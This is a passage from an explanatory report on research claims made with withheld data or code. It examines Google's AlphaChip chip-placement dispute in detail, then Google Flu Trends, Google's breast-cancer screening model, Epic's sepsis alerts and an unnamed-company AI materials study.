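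These figures count a paper as industry work if at least one author is affiliated with a company, so they include many collaborations with universities. Companies' share of conference papers has fallen since its peak between 2018 and 2021. Coakley and colleagues suggest that the remaining company papers may be essentially academic research, or work whose code no longer gives the company an advantage.

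The evidence that companies share less today comes mainly from reports on their flagship models, and the Transparency Index has no university models to compare them with. Conference statistics also leave out whatever a company decides not to publish, such as the papers that Google DeepMind researchers said were under embargo. A company could therefore withhold its most valuable work and still have a high sharing rate if it published the rest with code.

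## What was missing from Google's chip-design paper, and did it matter?

In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, published in *Nature* in June 2021, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google described a program that arranges the parts of a computer chip. They reported that it took less than six hours to produce layouts as good as, or better than, those on which engineers spend months. Google later named the program AlphaChip. People inside and outside the company have disputed the result ever since, because the researchers kept their test cases secret and the paper did not mention one of the method's inputs.

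### What macro placement is

A chip consists of dozens of blocks, such as memory controllers and computing cores, and engineers lay out each block separately. A block may contain a few hundred macros, which are large components such as memory units, and millions of standard cells, which are tiny logic gates. A file called the netlist records which components must be wired together. Macro placement means choosing where to put the macros so that the standard cells and wires fit around them.

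Shorter wires are better because long ones use more power and slow the chip down. Wires also need space, so a layout fails if too many have to cross the same area. The number of possible layouts for 1,000 groups of components on a grid of 1,000 squares has more than 2,500 digits. Design software may take up to 72 hours to evaluate one layout.

The Google researchers compared AlphaChip with three baselines. The first was the work of the human engineers who designed the previous generation of Google's AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU). The second was RePlAce, an academic program that treats components as electric charges repelling one another. The third was simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout, keeps the improvements, and sometimes accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck.

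### How AlphaChip works

AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, so it tries many layouts and gets a score for each. The *Nature* paper describes these steps:

1. Commercial software converts the engineers' description of a block into a netlist.
2. A program called hMETIS groups the standard cells into a few thousand clusters, keeping together cells that share many wires.
3. The software divides the block into a grid, with about 30 rows and 30 columns on average.
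4. A neural network places the macros one by one, starting with the largest, on the centers of squares. It can't use a square that would become more than 60% full.
5. A simpler method positions the clusters. It treats wires as springs that pull connected components together, and it pushes overlapping components apart.
6. The software calculates a proxy cost, which is a quick estimate of how bad the layout is.
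7. The training procedure adjusts the network's weights to lower that cost, and the network starts again on an empty grid.

The researchers first pre-trained the network on 20 TPU blocks for 48 hours, then trained it further on each new block for up to six hours. Finally, commercial software placed the standard cells around the macros and measured the result. The six hours in the paper's main claim therefore exclude pre-training, although one round can serve many blocks.

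The proxy cost has three parts:

proxy cost = wirelength + λ × congestion + γ × density

To estimate the wirelength, the software draws the smallest rectangle around all the points that a net (a set of connected points) has to join, and adds the rectangle's width and height:

HPWL = (max x − min x + 1) + (max y − min y + 1)

HPWL stands for half-perimeter wirelength. If a net joins the points (2, 3), (7, 5) and (4, 9), its estimated length is (7 − 2 + 1) + (9 − 3 + 1) = 13. The software increases the estimates for nets that join many points, then adds up the estimates for all nets. Congestion measures how crowded the wiring is in the worst squares, and density measures how full the squares are.

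The multipliers λ and γ set the weight given to crowding relative to wire length, and the *Nature* paper gives both as 0.01. In Google's released code, λ is 0.5 and γ is 1.0, according to *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), a study by Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego. Google engineers advised the group to use 0.5 for both.

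The multipliers in Google's paper and in its code weight the parts of the cost very differently. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, text dated November 2025) lists the parts of a cost that Google published for a public chip design: 0.098 for wirelength, 0.868 for congestion and 0.511 for density. With the multipliers in Google's paper, the total is 0.112, and wirelength accounts for 88% of it. With those in Google's code, the total is 1.043, and wirelength accounts for only 9%. Someone who rebuilt the program from Google's paper alone would have made one that mostly shortens wires, while Google's code mostly relieves crowding. But the choice of multipliers doesn't seem to decide the comparison with annealing. The San Diego group tried all three settings on two older test circuits, and annealing reached a lower cost than Google's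 code every time.

### What the paper reported

The *Nature* paper compares AlphaChip with human engineers and RePlAce on five TPU blocks. AlphaChip's wires were shorter than the engineers' on three blocks, but shorter than RePlAce's on only two. However, the researchers judged RePlAce's layouts for three blocks unusable because signals would arrive too late or the wires would be too crowded. The case against RePlAce depended more on timing and congestion than on wire length. Simulated annealing produced 14.4% longer wires and 24.1% more congestion than AlphaChip on average.

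Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher with a stake in the dispute, considers the timing results weak evidence. In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), he points out that the proxy cost includes no measure of timing and that timing varies a lot between runs. The San Diego group's measurements support him. When the group trained AlphaChip nine times on one design, the total lateness of the signals averaged 160 nanoseconds, with a standard deviation of 88. The *Nature* paper gives one timing result per block, with no measure of spread. It does report almost no variation across eight random starting values, but only for the proxy cost and its parts.

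The San Diego group also checked whether layouts with a lower proxy cost make better chips. The correlation between proxy cost and final wire length was 0.40, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement, but it was below 0.1 for both measures of timing. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, a reply to the critics, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) answer that machine learning often uses estimates only weakly related to the real goal. That is true, but it defends the method better than it defends timing results from five blocks.

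### What the authors withheld

| Missing input | What the paper said | What outsiders can get now |
|---|---|---|
| The five test blocks | Confidential; up to a few hundred macros each | Nothing more |
| The 20 training blocks | A general description | Weights pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks, since August 2024, but not the blocks |
| The code | Available on reasonable request | Most of it, since 2022; two parts only in a form that computers can run but people can't read |
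| Starting coordinates | Nothing | An explanation, and the code that uses them |

The paper acknowledges that it withheld the test blocks, but it also doesn't give the number and sizes of the macros in each block or how full the blocks were. These figures would have shown how hard the test cases were. Nor does the paper describe the human engineers' experience or the hours they spent.

The researchers could have added a public test. They used Ariane, a public processor design, to show that pre-training speeds up learning, but compared AlphaChip with the baselines only on private blocks. Goldie and colleagues note that a 2021 follow-up paper used public circuits from a 2015 contest. Markov replies that those circuits have only a few macros each, so they hardly test macro placement.

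The released code has gaps too. Goldie and colleagues call AlphaChip fully open-source, since anyone can read every line of the reinforcement-learning part and run the rest. Cheng and colleagues disagree, because Google has not published readable code for calculating the proxy cost or positioning the clusters, and they had to work out both by experiment. Markov says the code for Google's annealing baseline is also missing, so outsiders can't check whether the researchers tested that baseline fairly.

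### The starting coordinates

The clusters that hMETIS makes can be very uneven in size. To even them out, Google used a rough layout of the whole block, with a position for every component, which commercial software had already produced. According to Markov, the software came from Synopsys, a leading maker of chip-design tools. The *Nature* paper says that the software was given the size of the block and the location of its external connections, but does not say that the clustering step used the software's layout. This was an undeclared omission, because readers would have assumed that AlphaChip started without any layout.

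Outsiders learned in 2022 that Google's code for the clustering step requires every component in the netlist to have coordinates already. The San Diego group began asking Google engineers questions in April of that year and saw the requirement in the code, which Google published in June. In 2023 the group wrote that this had not been apparent during peer review. However, its 2025 update lists the reviewers' published correspondence among the documents that discuss the coordinates, so the reviewers may have known about them when readers of the paper did not.

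In the 2023 study, the group tested whether the coordinates helped AlphaChip by replacing them with useless ones, stacking all the components on a single point. They tried this with three different points. On Ariane, AlphaChip's wires were 7% to 10% shorter with the real coordinates. Markov treats this as proof that the hidden input mattered.

Goldie and colleagues object that giving every component the same coordinates ruins the clusters, so it doesn't show what happens without coordinates. In their own test, they skipped the step that uses coordinates and set hMETIS to make more balanced clusters. On one TPU block, the wires were about 1% shorter than with coordinates, but the block is private, so nobody else can repeat the test. They add that the neural network never sees the starting layout.

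The San Diego group's later results are closer to Google's. In 2025 it repeated its experiment with newer code, longer training and a more modern version of Ariane, and added a run with no coordinates. This time the real coordinates gave the longest wires, at 1.03 meters, against 0.95 to 0.99 meters in the other four runs. Identical runs can differ by about 0.04 meters, so part of this gap may be chance, but the coordinates gave no visible advantage. Google's paper should have disclosed them, but the evidence that they improved its results is now weak.

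### Running AlphaChip on public chips

The larger question is whether AlphaChip beats older methods on chips that anyone can examine. The 2023 study used Ariane (133 macros), BlackParrot (220), and MemPool Group (324). The group prepared each design for 45- and 12-nanometer manufacturing technologies and compared Google's code with RePlAce, Nvidia's newer AutoDMP, commercial software from Cadence (a rival of Synopsys), human engineers, and the group's own version of simulated annealing.

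Annealing produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in five of the six cases, and human engineers did better than AlphaChip on the two larger designs. AlphaChip had better overall timing than annealing in four cases. On each of 17 public circuits from 2004, annealing achieved a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip.

The 2025 update addresses many of Google's objections to that study. It adds 7-nanometer versions of the designs and uses the weights that Google pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks. The table gives the total length of the finished wiring in meters, and shorter is better.

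| Design | AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | Annealing | RePlAce | Cadence | Human engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane, 45 nm | 5.00 | 3.98 | 5.13 | 4.06 | 4.68 |
| BlackParrot, 45 nm | 33.2 | 28.9 | 26.9 | 23.1 | 25.9 |
| MemPool Group, 45 nm | 112.5 | 115.2 | 113.3 | 102.9 | 107.6 |
| Ariane, 7 nm | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.18 |
| BlackParrot, 7 nm | 8.88 | 7.27 | 6.72 | 6.10 | 6.52 |
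| MemPool Group, 7 nm | 27.2 | 26.9 | 26.2 | 23.3 | 24.6 |

AlphaChip's wires were 9% to 45% longer than Cadence's in all six cases. AlphaChip beat annealing once, RePlAce twice and the human engineers once. The results at 12 nanometers, which the group could publish only as ratios, were similar. AlphaChip did better on timing, beating annealing in six of the nine cases overall.

AlphaChip also needed far more computing. On the 45-nanometer BlackParrot, it ran for 64 hours on eight graphics processors (GPUs) and hundreds of ordinary processor threads. The group put this at about 21,500 processor-hours, counting one GPU as ten ordinary processors, as the *Nature* paper does. Annealing took about 900 processor-hours, and Cadence's software took fewer than three.

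### Google's objections and the replies

The strongest objection from Goldie and colleagues is that the 2023 study did not pre-train AlphaChip. They compare this to judging a Go program that has never seen a game. On Ariane, they write, a network without pre-training took 48 hours to approach the results a pre-trained one reached in six. The San Diego group answers that Google's code did not then include pre-training scripts, and that Google's instructions described results without pre-training as comparable to or better than those in the paper. Goldie and colleagues reply that users could always pre-train by running the program on several designs.

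The update makes most of this argument unnecessary, because it uses Google's own pre-trained weights. On the 45-nanometer BlackParrot, they cut the wiring from 47.8 to 33.2 meters, but every baseline still did better. On the 45-nanometer Ariane, they made the result slightly worse.

Goldie and colleagues also complain that the 2023 study gave AlphaChip too little computing power. It used 26 parallel processes to collect training examples and eight GPUs, while the *Nature* team had used 512 processes and 16 GPUs. In the update, Cheng and colleagues increased the processes to 256 but kept the eight GPUs. They cite a follow-up paper by Google researchers, which recommends eight GPUs and suggests that more processes would save time without improving the layouts. Even with this smaller setup, the group reached a proxy cost of 0.761 on a version of Ariane, the one 7-nanometer design Google has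 made public. That is slightly better than the 0.787 in Google's own published run, so it is unlikely that the group was running the program badly.

According to Goldie and colleagues, the 2023 study also stopped training too early. They found that none of the four training curves published by the 2023 group had settled. For the update, that group doubled the length of training and restarted failed runs at least twice, but some runs still failed. Without pre-training, AlphaChip never found a good solution for the 7-nanometer MemPool Group or for a version of Ariane four times the normal size. One run could succeed while another with identical settings failed.

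The last major complaint is about the test designs. Google's chips use technologies below 7 nanometers, and Goldie and colleagues argue that 45- and 12-nanometer designs pose different problems, especially in wiring. The 7-nanometer tests address much of this objection but not all of it, because most of them use an academic model of a 7-nanometer process, and Google's public Ariane file lacks the timing data needed for a complete test.

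Goldie and colleagues add that the San Diego group itself withheld inputs. They say they asked more than ten times for the netlists behind the 45-nanometer results and never received them. The 12-nanometer designs are proprietary. Cheng and colleagues now publish their data and scripts, but concede they cannot regenerate the clustered netlists from 2023, because hMETIS gives a different result each time it runs.

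Part of the disagreement is about whether Google engineers approved the 2023 study. The study says that the engineers ran their own copy of AlphaChip on one of the group's designs and got similar results, and Markov says that they reviewed the work without objecting. Goldie and colleagues say that the engineers confirmed only a simple test without pre-training, and that the group ignored their concerns about computing power and settings.

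They also consider it unfair to compare a 2021 method with commercial software released later. The group therefore tested versions of Cadence's software going back to the 2019 generation, and all of them produced shorter wires than AlphaChip on the 7-nanometer Ariane.

### The evidence from Google's own chips

Google's strongest evidence is its own use of AlphaChip. Goldie and colleagues report that Google used AlphaChip layouts for 10 blocks of one TPU in 2020, 15 of the next in 2021, 25 of Trillium in 2022, and seven of Axion, a general-purpose processor, in 2024. They say AlphaChip's lead over human engineers grew with each TPU. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* includes charts of the number of blocks and the average saving in wire length. The Taiwanese chip company MediaTek has said that it extended the method for its own chips.

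Markov suggests that Google may have chosen an inferior tool because it was developed in-house, and used it on blocks that don't limit the chip's speed. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, since TPUs are a multibillion-dollar project and the TPU team took a long time to trust the layouts. Their argument is stronger, because engineers with deadlines are very unlikely to have used more AlphaChip layouts in each new TPU generation if the layouts caused trouble.

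Use in production still doesn't show that AlphaChip beats the alternatives. Google's charts compare it with the company's own engineers, not with annealing or current commercial software. Goldie and colleagues describe a blind comparison from May 2020, in which Google's engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing what had produced them. AlphaChip beat one commercial program on 13 blocks and lost on four, and beat another on 15 and lost on one. The vendors' licenses forbid publishing such comparisons in detail, so outsiders can't verify the result.

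Google's evidence and the San Diego results could both be right if AlphaChip does well on TPU blocks, because it was trained on similar designs, and poorly on unfamiliar ones. Markov infers from the reviewers' correspondence and from advice by Google engineers that TPU blocks are also less tightly packed than typical commercial designs, which would make them easier to lay out. Nobody outside Google can check this without the figures the paper left out.

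### The internal critique and the lawsuit

A second group inside Google reached conclusions like San Diego's before any outsider did. Its draft, *Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement*, gave simulated annealing more kinds of moves and a better starting layout, and concluded that annealing then usually beat AlphaChip in less time. The group had access to Google's own code and tested 20 TPU blocks as well as the 17 public circuits from 2004.

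Google refused to let the group publish. According to court papers that Goldie and colleagues cite, an internal committee decided in early 2022 that the draft's claims were "not scientifically backed by the experiments". The committee noted that another team had reproduced AlphaChip's results on the original data, and thought this cast doubt on the draft's figures. Goldie and colleagues say that they sent the committee short scripts that got much better results from AlphaChip than the draft reported.

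In March 2022 Google fired Satrajit Chatterjee, an engineer who had led the critique. He sued in California for wrongful dismissal, alleging that the company had punished him for objecting to fraud. He says Google was negotiating a large cloud-computing deal at the time and withholding its own test results. He also alleges that subordinates of Jeff Dean, a senior author of the *Nature* paper, ran the committee.

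Google has filed a sworn statement by one of its investigators, who says Chatterjee told her that he suspected fraud but had no evidence. The court refused Google's request to dismiss the case, finding that Chatterjee had plausibly alleged retaliation. The ruling did not decide whether his allegations are true or whether the research was fraudulent.

### Nature's inquiry

*Nature* had published a commentary by Kahng alongside the paper in 2021, in which he expected the chip industry to try to replicate the work. In September 2023 the journal attached an editor's note to the paper, warning readers that critics had questioned its performance claims and that the editors were investigating. Kahng retracted his commentary at about the same time because, according to the retraction notice, new information about the methods had changed his assessment.

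A year later the editors removed the warning without explanation and published an addendum that described the use of starting coordinates and announced the release of pre-trained weights. Google did not release the TPU blocks.

Goldie and colleagues say *Nature* carried out a second round of peer review and found entirely in their favor. They quote an email from one of its senior editors, Karl Ziemelis, who preferred an addendum to a correction because "there is little that actually needs correcting". Markov argues that the addendum addressed none of the major concerns, and that adding one more result on a private block made matters worse. He also says the journal had accepted the paper on condition that the authors release their code and data.

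The email is good evidence that the editors found no error serious enough to correct. It doesn't show that they confirmed AlphaChip's superiority, which they could hardly have done without running it against good baselines. The paper also needed an addendum to explain the coordinates, which supports the complaint that it had been incomplete.

### The critic's own omission

Markov accused the *Nature* authors of withholding information that readers needed, but he appears to have done the same. *The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023), a first version of his article, relied on "two independent evaluations" of AlphaChip, one by the San Diego group and one by the critics inside Google. According to Goldie and colleagues, Markov co-wrote the internal critique, left his name out of the reference to it, linked to a copy without any authors' names, and admitted his part on LinkedIn in a post he later deleted.

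In the version that *Communications of the ACM* published in November 2024, Markov calls the evaluations "separate" instead. He also argues that findings are more trustworthy when groups with no members in common agree, and he thanks both evaluation teams for their dedication to science. He belonged to one of those teams, which readers would not have guessed from the article.

Goldie and colleagues add that Markov did not disclose his senior job at Synopsys, whose commercial tools compete with AlphaChip. Both facts are relevant to how far readers should trust his selection of the evidence. By 2026 the journal had placed an expression of concern on his article, saying it was investigating the article's content and "transparency of disclosure".

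The other participants have interests too. Cheng and Kahng helped create RePlAce, one of the baselines the *Nature* paper claimed to beat, though they disclose this in their references and their published tests also show RePlAce losing. Goldie and Mirhoseini have reputations to defend and have since left Google to start a chip-design company, Ricursive.

Markov's omission weakens his claim that two independent groups agree. It doesn't affect the San Diego measurements, because he was not part of that group and others can rerun its published files. A reviewer of the 2025 update independently replicated its annealing results.

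### What is still in dispute

Neither side denies that the clustering step used coordinates from commercial software, or that all the paper's comparisons with other methods used private blocks. Since the paper, Google has not published a comparison with good baselines on modern public designs. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published study in which anyone outside Google had reproduced the paper's claims.

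Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told Communications of the ACM that "people cannot say the claims are wrong" but that Google could have published results on public benchmarks. Patrick Madden, who has written about chip-design benchmarks, made a similar point in an earlier report in the magazine. He said every company has secrets, so companies run what they like in private and compare results on public designs. In December 2024 the magazine's editor in chief, James Larus, invited Dean and his co-authors to submit a technical response for peer review.

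On public designs, the released version of AlphaChip is therefore no better than older methods, at least by wire length and computing resources used, and that evidence still holds after Google's main objections. Google says AlphaChip is better on the company's own blocks, but nobody else can test that claim. Google could narrow this gap in the evidence by running its internal version on the San Diego designs, or by publishing disguised versions of a few old TPU blocks.

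The allegation of misconduct is further from resolution. No court or journal has found misconduct by the *Nature* authors, and the US federal misconduct rules cover only federally funded research. Critics who base an accusation on the coordinates would now have to account for the San Diego group's own finding that removing them made little difference. To support an accusation of selective reporting over the five blocks the authors chose to present, critics would need Google's results on the others.

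## What happened in other cases where the data were withheld?

As with AlphaChip, outsiders lacked data or code in four other disputes, but in some of them they could check the claim against an independent record.

### Google Flu Trends

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks flu by measuring the share of doctor visits in which patients have flu-like symptoms. Its figures take one to two weeks to appear. *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2009) described how Google could produce similar figures within about a day, using only what people typed into its search engine. Five of the six authors worked at Google and one at the CDC. Google had already put the estimates on a public website, Google Flu Trends.

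The researchers began with the 50 million most common searches in the United States. They tested how well the weekly popularity of each one, taken alone, matched the CDC's figures in nine regions, which meant fitting 450 million models. They ranked the searches by how well they matched, added them together from the top of the list down, and found that the total fitted best with 45 searches. The final model was a single equation:

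logit(I) = a × logit(Q) + e

Here I is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, Q is the share of all searches that match one of the 45 queries, a is a number learned from the data, and e is the error. The logit of a share p is ln(p / (1 − p)). Over 42 later weeks that the researchers had set aside, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

Google never published the 45 searches. The paper gives only their topics, such as 11 searches about complications of flu and eight about cold and flu remedies. Google explained why in 2013, in *Google Disease Trends* by Copeland, Romano and colleagues. When the site launched, the New York Times printed one of the real searches, and traffic on that search rose immediately. Google expected that publishing the whole list would distort the estimates and make the service useless.

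#### Why 50 million candidates are a problem

The researchers fitted their final model to 1,152 data points, or 128 weeks in each of nine regions. Flu rises and falls once a year, and these points covered only four winters.

Suppose a million of the 50 million searches are for winter topics unrelated to flu, and that flu and each of these searches peak in a random one of ten weeks each winter. Each search then has a 1 in 10 chance of peaking in the same week as flu in any year, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so four years in a row. About 100 unrelated searches would match the flu peak in all four years by luck, and each would have only a 1 in 10 chance of matching it again in the fifth.

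The real test was harder to pass by chance, because a search had to match in all nine regions, but 19 of the top 100 searches still had nothing to do with flu. Some were about high school basketball, and the 81st was "oscar nominations". The researchers classified all 45 searches in the model as related to flu. They say the model fit best with 45, although critics later accused them of removing unrelated searches by hand. *Survey data and human computation for improved flu tracking*, a later study of the same problem, concludes that the method was bound to pick up some false matches.

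The searches that threw off the model's estimates were probably less obviously unrelated to flu than those about basketball. Two years after the *Nature* paper, *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) gave a breakdown of the original model by category, with one sample search for each. About three quarters of the model's search volume concerned complications such as pneumonia, related diseases such as strep throat, and antibiotics. People look these up every winter, whether or not they have flu.

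#### The misses

In spring 2009, a new H1N1 flu strain reached the United States outside the normal season. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, found that Flu Trends registered about 3% of the extra illness that the CDC recorded in that first wave. Google replaced the model in September 2009 with one that used about 160 searches, only 11 of them from the old list.

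The new model erred in the other direction, with estimates that were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. For the week of January 13, 2013, it estimated that flu-like illness accounted for 10.56% of doctor visits, while the CDC's figure was 4.52%. A simple projection from weeks-old CDC reports had a smaller average error than Flu Trends.

Google usually measured accuracy by correlation, which hid much of this. Correlation shows whether two lines rise and fall together, so an estimate that is exactly double the truth every week has a perfect correlation of 1. Olson and colleagues found that in the 2012–13 season Flu Trends still tracked the CDC's figures closely, with an R² (the square of the correlation) of 0.90, but overstated the extra illness by a factor of 2.7.

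#### Disagreement over the cause

Copeland and colleagues blamed news coverage, which had led worried people who weren't ill to search for flu. The software removed sudden spikes in searches but had not been built to handle a surge that lasted a whole season. Critics replied that one season's panic couldn't explain two years of overestimates, and they suspected Google's changes to its search engine. In 2011 Google had begun suggesting related searches, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms, so some flu searches could have become more common even if flu itself had not.

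Outsiders couldn't settle this without the list. Critics tried to rebuild it with Google Correlate, a public tool that finds searches matching a given trend, but the tool returned none of the sample searches Google had published. Olson and colleagues wrote that the secrecy made it difficult to find the reasons for the errors or to recommend improvements.

Google's own tests point to a third cause, which is that the model was old. Copeland and colleagues reran the worst week with other models:

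| Estimate for the week of January 13, 2013 | Share of doctor visits |
|---|---|
| CDC | 4.52% |
| Flu Trends as published | 10.56% |
| The same model, retrained on data up to 2012 | 8.21% |
| The closest of three new models | 5.82% |

Retraining alone would have removed about two fifths of the error in Google Flu Trends, and a different statistical method would have removed most of it. Google ran these tests after it knew the right answer, which favors the new models. *Some models are useful, but for how long?* (2024), an analysis of when to retrain prediction models, also concludes that Google should have retrained Flu Trends before 2011.

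Google's employees gave inconsistent accounts of how often they updated the Google Flu Trends models. Cook and colleagues wrote in 2011 that Google updated them every year. Copeland and colleagues wrote in 2013 that Google had not updated them, because the 2009 version was doing well. In *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*, Stefansen (2014) wrote that the original model was retrained once a year. A reader with dated versions of the model could have checked which account was correct.

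#### After the dispute

For the 2014–15 season, Google built a model that used CDC figures as they arrived. In August 2015 it closed the public site and offered the data to research institutions instead, as it announced in *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015). The company told the trade publication MobiHealthNews, for its story *Google Flu Trends website shuts down*, that the decision did not reflect a lack of confidence in the data.

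Researchers improved on Flu Trends without seeing the 45 searches. Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015) combined past CDC figures with search data that Google makes public, and their estimates were more accurate than those of every version of Flu Trends. Kandula and Shaman (2019) showed in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* that the original service was also better than its reputation. The CDC revises its figures for weeks, so they compared Flu Trends with the provisional figures that officials had at the time. Excluding the disastrous 2012–13 season, the squared error of Flu Trends was about 2.5 times that of the provisional figures. When they corrected each estimate using the previous three weeks of data, the error fell by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13, and the corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's provisional figures.

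All of this was possible because Google published its estimates every week and the CDC published the figures they were meant to predict. Outsiders could see that the estimates were wrong, but not why, because the list was secret.

### Google's breast-cancer screening model

On January 1, 2020, *Nature* published *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, by McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google. They tested a program that reads mammograms (breast X-rays) on about 3,000 women in the United States and, as AuntMinnieEurope reported in *Large Google Health study gives boost to breast AI*, almost 26,000 in Britain. Compared with the original radiologists' decisions, the program reduced false positives (healthy women wrongly flagged) by 5.7 percentage points in the American data and 1.2 in the British. It also missed fewer cancers in both.

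The researchers disclosed that they had withheld the training code, the weights and the American images. They wrote that the code depended too heavily on Google's internal tools and hardware to be released, and that the supplement described the method well enough for others to rebuild it.

#### The objection

In October 2020 *Nature* published *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, a reply by Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020). The signatories included Joelle Pineau, who had launched the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, and Anshul Kundaje, who four years later called the AlphaFold 3 paper an advertisement.

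They checked whether the supplement was enough to rebuild the program, which consists of three neural networks. For two of the networks, the paper did not state how long training lasted or the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step. It also did not describe how the researchers had randomly altered the training images, a common way to stretch a dataset that can change a model's accuracy considerably. The paper did not disclose these omissions. Google had told readers that the description was sufficient, and only someone who tried to rebuild the program would have discovered what was missing.

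Haibe-Kains and colleagues accepted that hospitals can't always publish patients' images. They proposed that authors who can't share images release the program's prediction for each patient along with the correct answer, or let a few independent investigators see the data. They also thought that Google could have released its code even if nobody else could run it.

#### Google's reply

In a reply printed with the objection, seven of Google's researchers thanked the critics for pointing out the missing settings and supplied those settings in an addendum. They said that any researcher could apply for the British images, and that another group had already published results on that dataset. The American images belonged to a hospital system, so Google's researchers had no right to share them.

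They refused to release the rest. They wrote that most of the program used code Google had already made public, and that the remainder mainly moved data around inside the company and had little scientific value. They said they were keeping the finished model private because regulators would probably treat it as a medical device, hospitals might misuse an unapproved device, and the weights might reveal something about the patients whose images had trained it. They also gave a commercial reason, that developing medical technology had to remain a "sustainable venture".

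The medical-device argument is a good reason not to post the model for anyone to download, but a weaker reason not to lend it to a few research hospitals under contract. The reply did not address the proposal to publish predictions and correct answers, and none of Google's reasons seems to rule it out. A file listing the prediction and correct answer for each patient would have let anyone recompute the 5.7-point figure without access to the images or the model's weights.

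#### What later tests cover

In 2022 Google licensed the technology to iCAD, a company that sells software for reading mammograms. The strongest evidence since then that AI can help with screening comes from a Swedish trial of a different program, Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint. Researchers randomly assigned about 80,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. In the first results, published in 2023, radiologists using the program found 244 cancers, compared with 203 in the standard group, and did 44% fewer readings. In the final results, from 2026, cancers diagnosed between screenings were no more common with AI.

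The trial supports the *Nature* paper's general claim but doesn't test Google's figures. A hospital choosing between products can't infer from Transpara's results how Google's program would perform on its patients.

### Epic's sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and delays in giving antibiotics can be fatal. Epic Systems, the largest American supplier of hospital record software, built a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic developed the model from about 405,000 patient records at three health systems and reported an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documentation. It hadn't published the model or the evidence for those figures in a journal, so hospitals that bought the software largely had to trust Epic.

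The range of 0.76 to 0.83 refers to the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

Researchers at the University of Michigan, led by Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh, could test this because their hospital ran the software. In a 2021 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, they compared the scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63.

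The Michigan team also calculated how many alerts the software would raise at a score of 6 or higher, a threshold within the range Epic recommended, because an AUC alone doesn't show this. For every 1,000 stays, it would have raised alerts on about 181 patients. About 22 of them had sepsis or developed it, and the other 159 were false alarms. The software would have missed another 44 patients with sepsis. Doctors had already started treating many of the patients it caught. Across the whole study, it flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients with an alert.

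Epic answered that the Michigan researchers had not tuned the model to their hospital, as customers are supposed to do before using it. Tuning the threshold would have changed the balance between missed cases and false alarms but not the AUC, which does not depend on any threshold.

The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures probably came partly from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had trained the model on billing codes and the time when clinicians stepped in, while the Michigan team used standard clinical criteria. The model's inputs also included whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. A model that uses this information can seem to predict an illness that the doctor has already recognized. This form of the leakage described earlier can raise the score without helping patients.

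The health news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model. The new version relied less on antibiotic orders and used a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, and Epic advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. In 2024 another Michigan study, in the journal *NEJM AI*, measured how much the original version depended on doctors' actions. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers used scores from the whole hospital stay, but 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also removed scores recorded after a doctor ordered a blood culture, a test for infection, the figure fell to about 50%, no better than guessing.

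A model with a poor AUC can still be useful if it prompts people to act. At MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, researchers randomly assigned about 600 emergency patients to ordinary care or to care in which the Epic alerts also went to doctors and a pharmacist. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group. The pharmacist's involvement may account for some of that difference.

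### The materials laboratory that nobody could name

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rogers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted the paper *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. He wrote that a large American company had introduced an AI tool for designing new materials to 1,018 of its scientists, in randomly ordered waves. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and the best scientists gained most. Economists had little other evidence about how AI affects research, and two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the paper in the press.

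The paper did not name the company. Toner-Rogers presented this as a condition of access to the data, and economists often accept such terms. The paper declared the omission, but it left readers almost no way to check its claims. They couldn't ask the company whether the experiment had taken place, look up its patents, or judge whether one company was likely to employ so many scientists on this kind of work.

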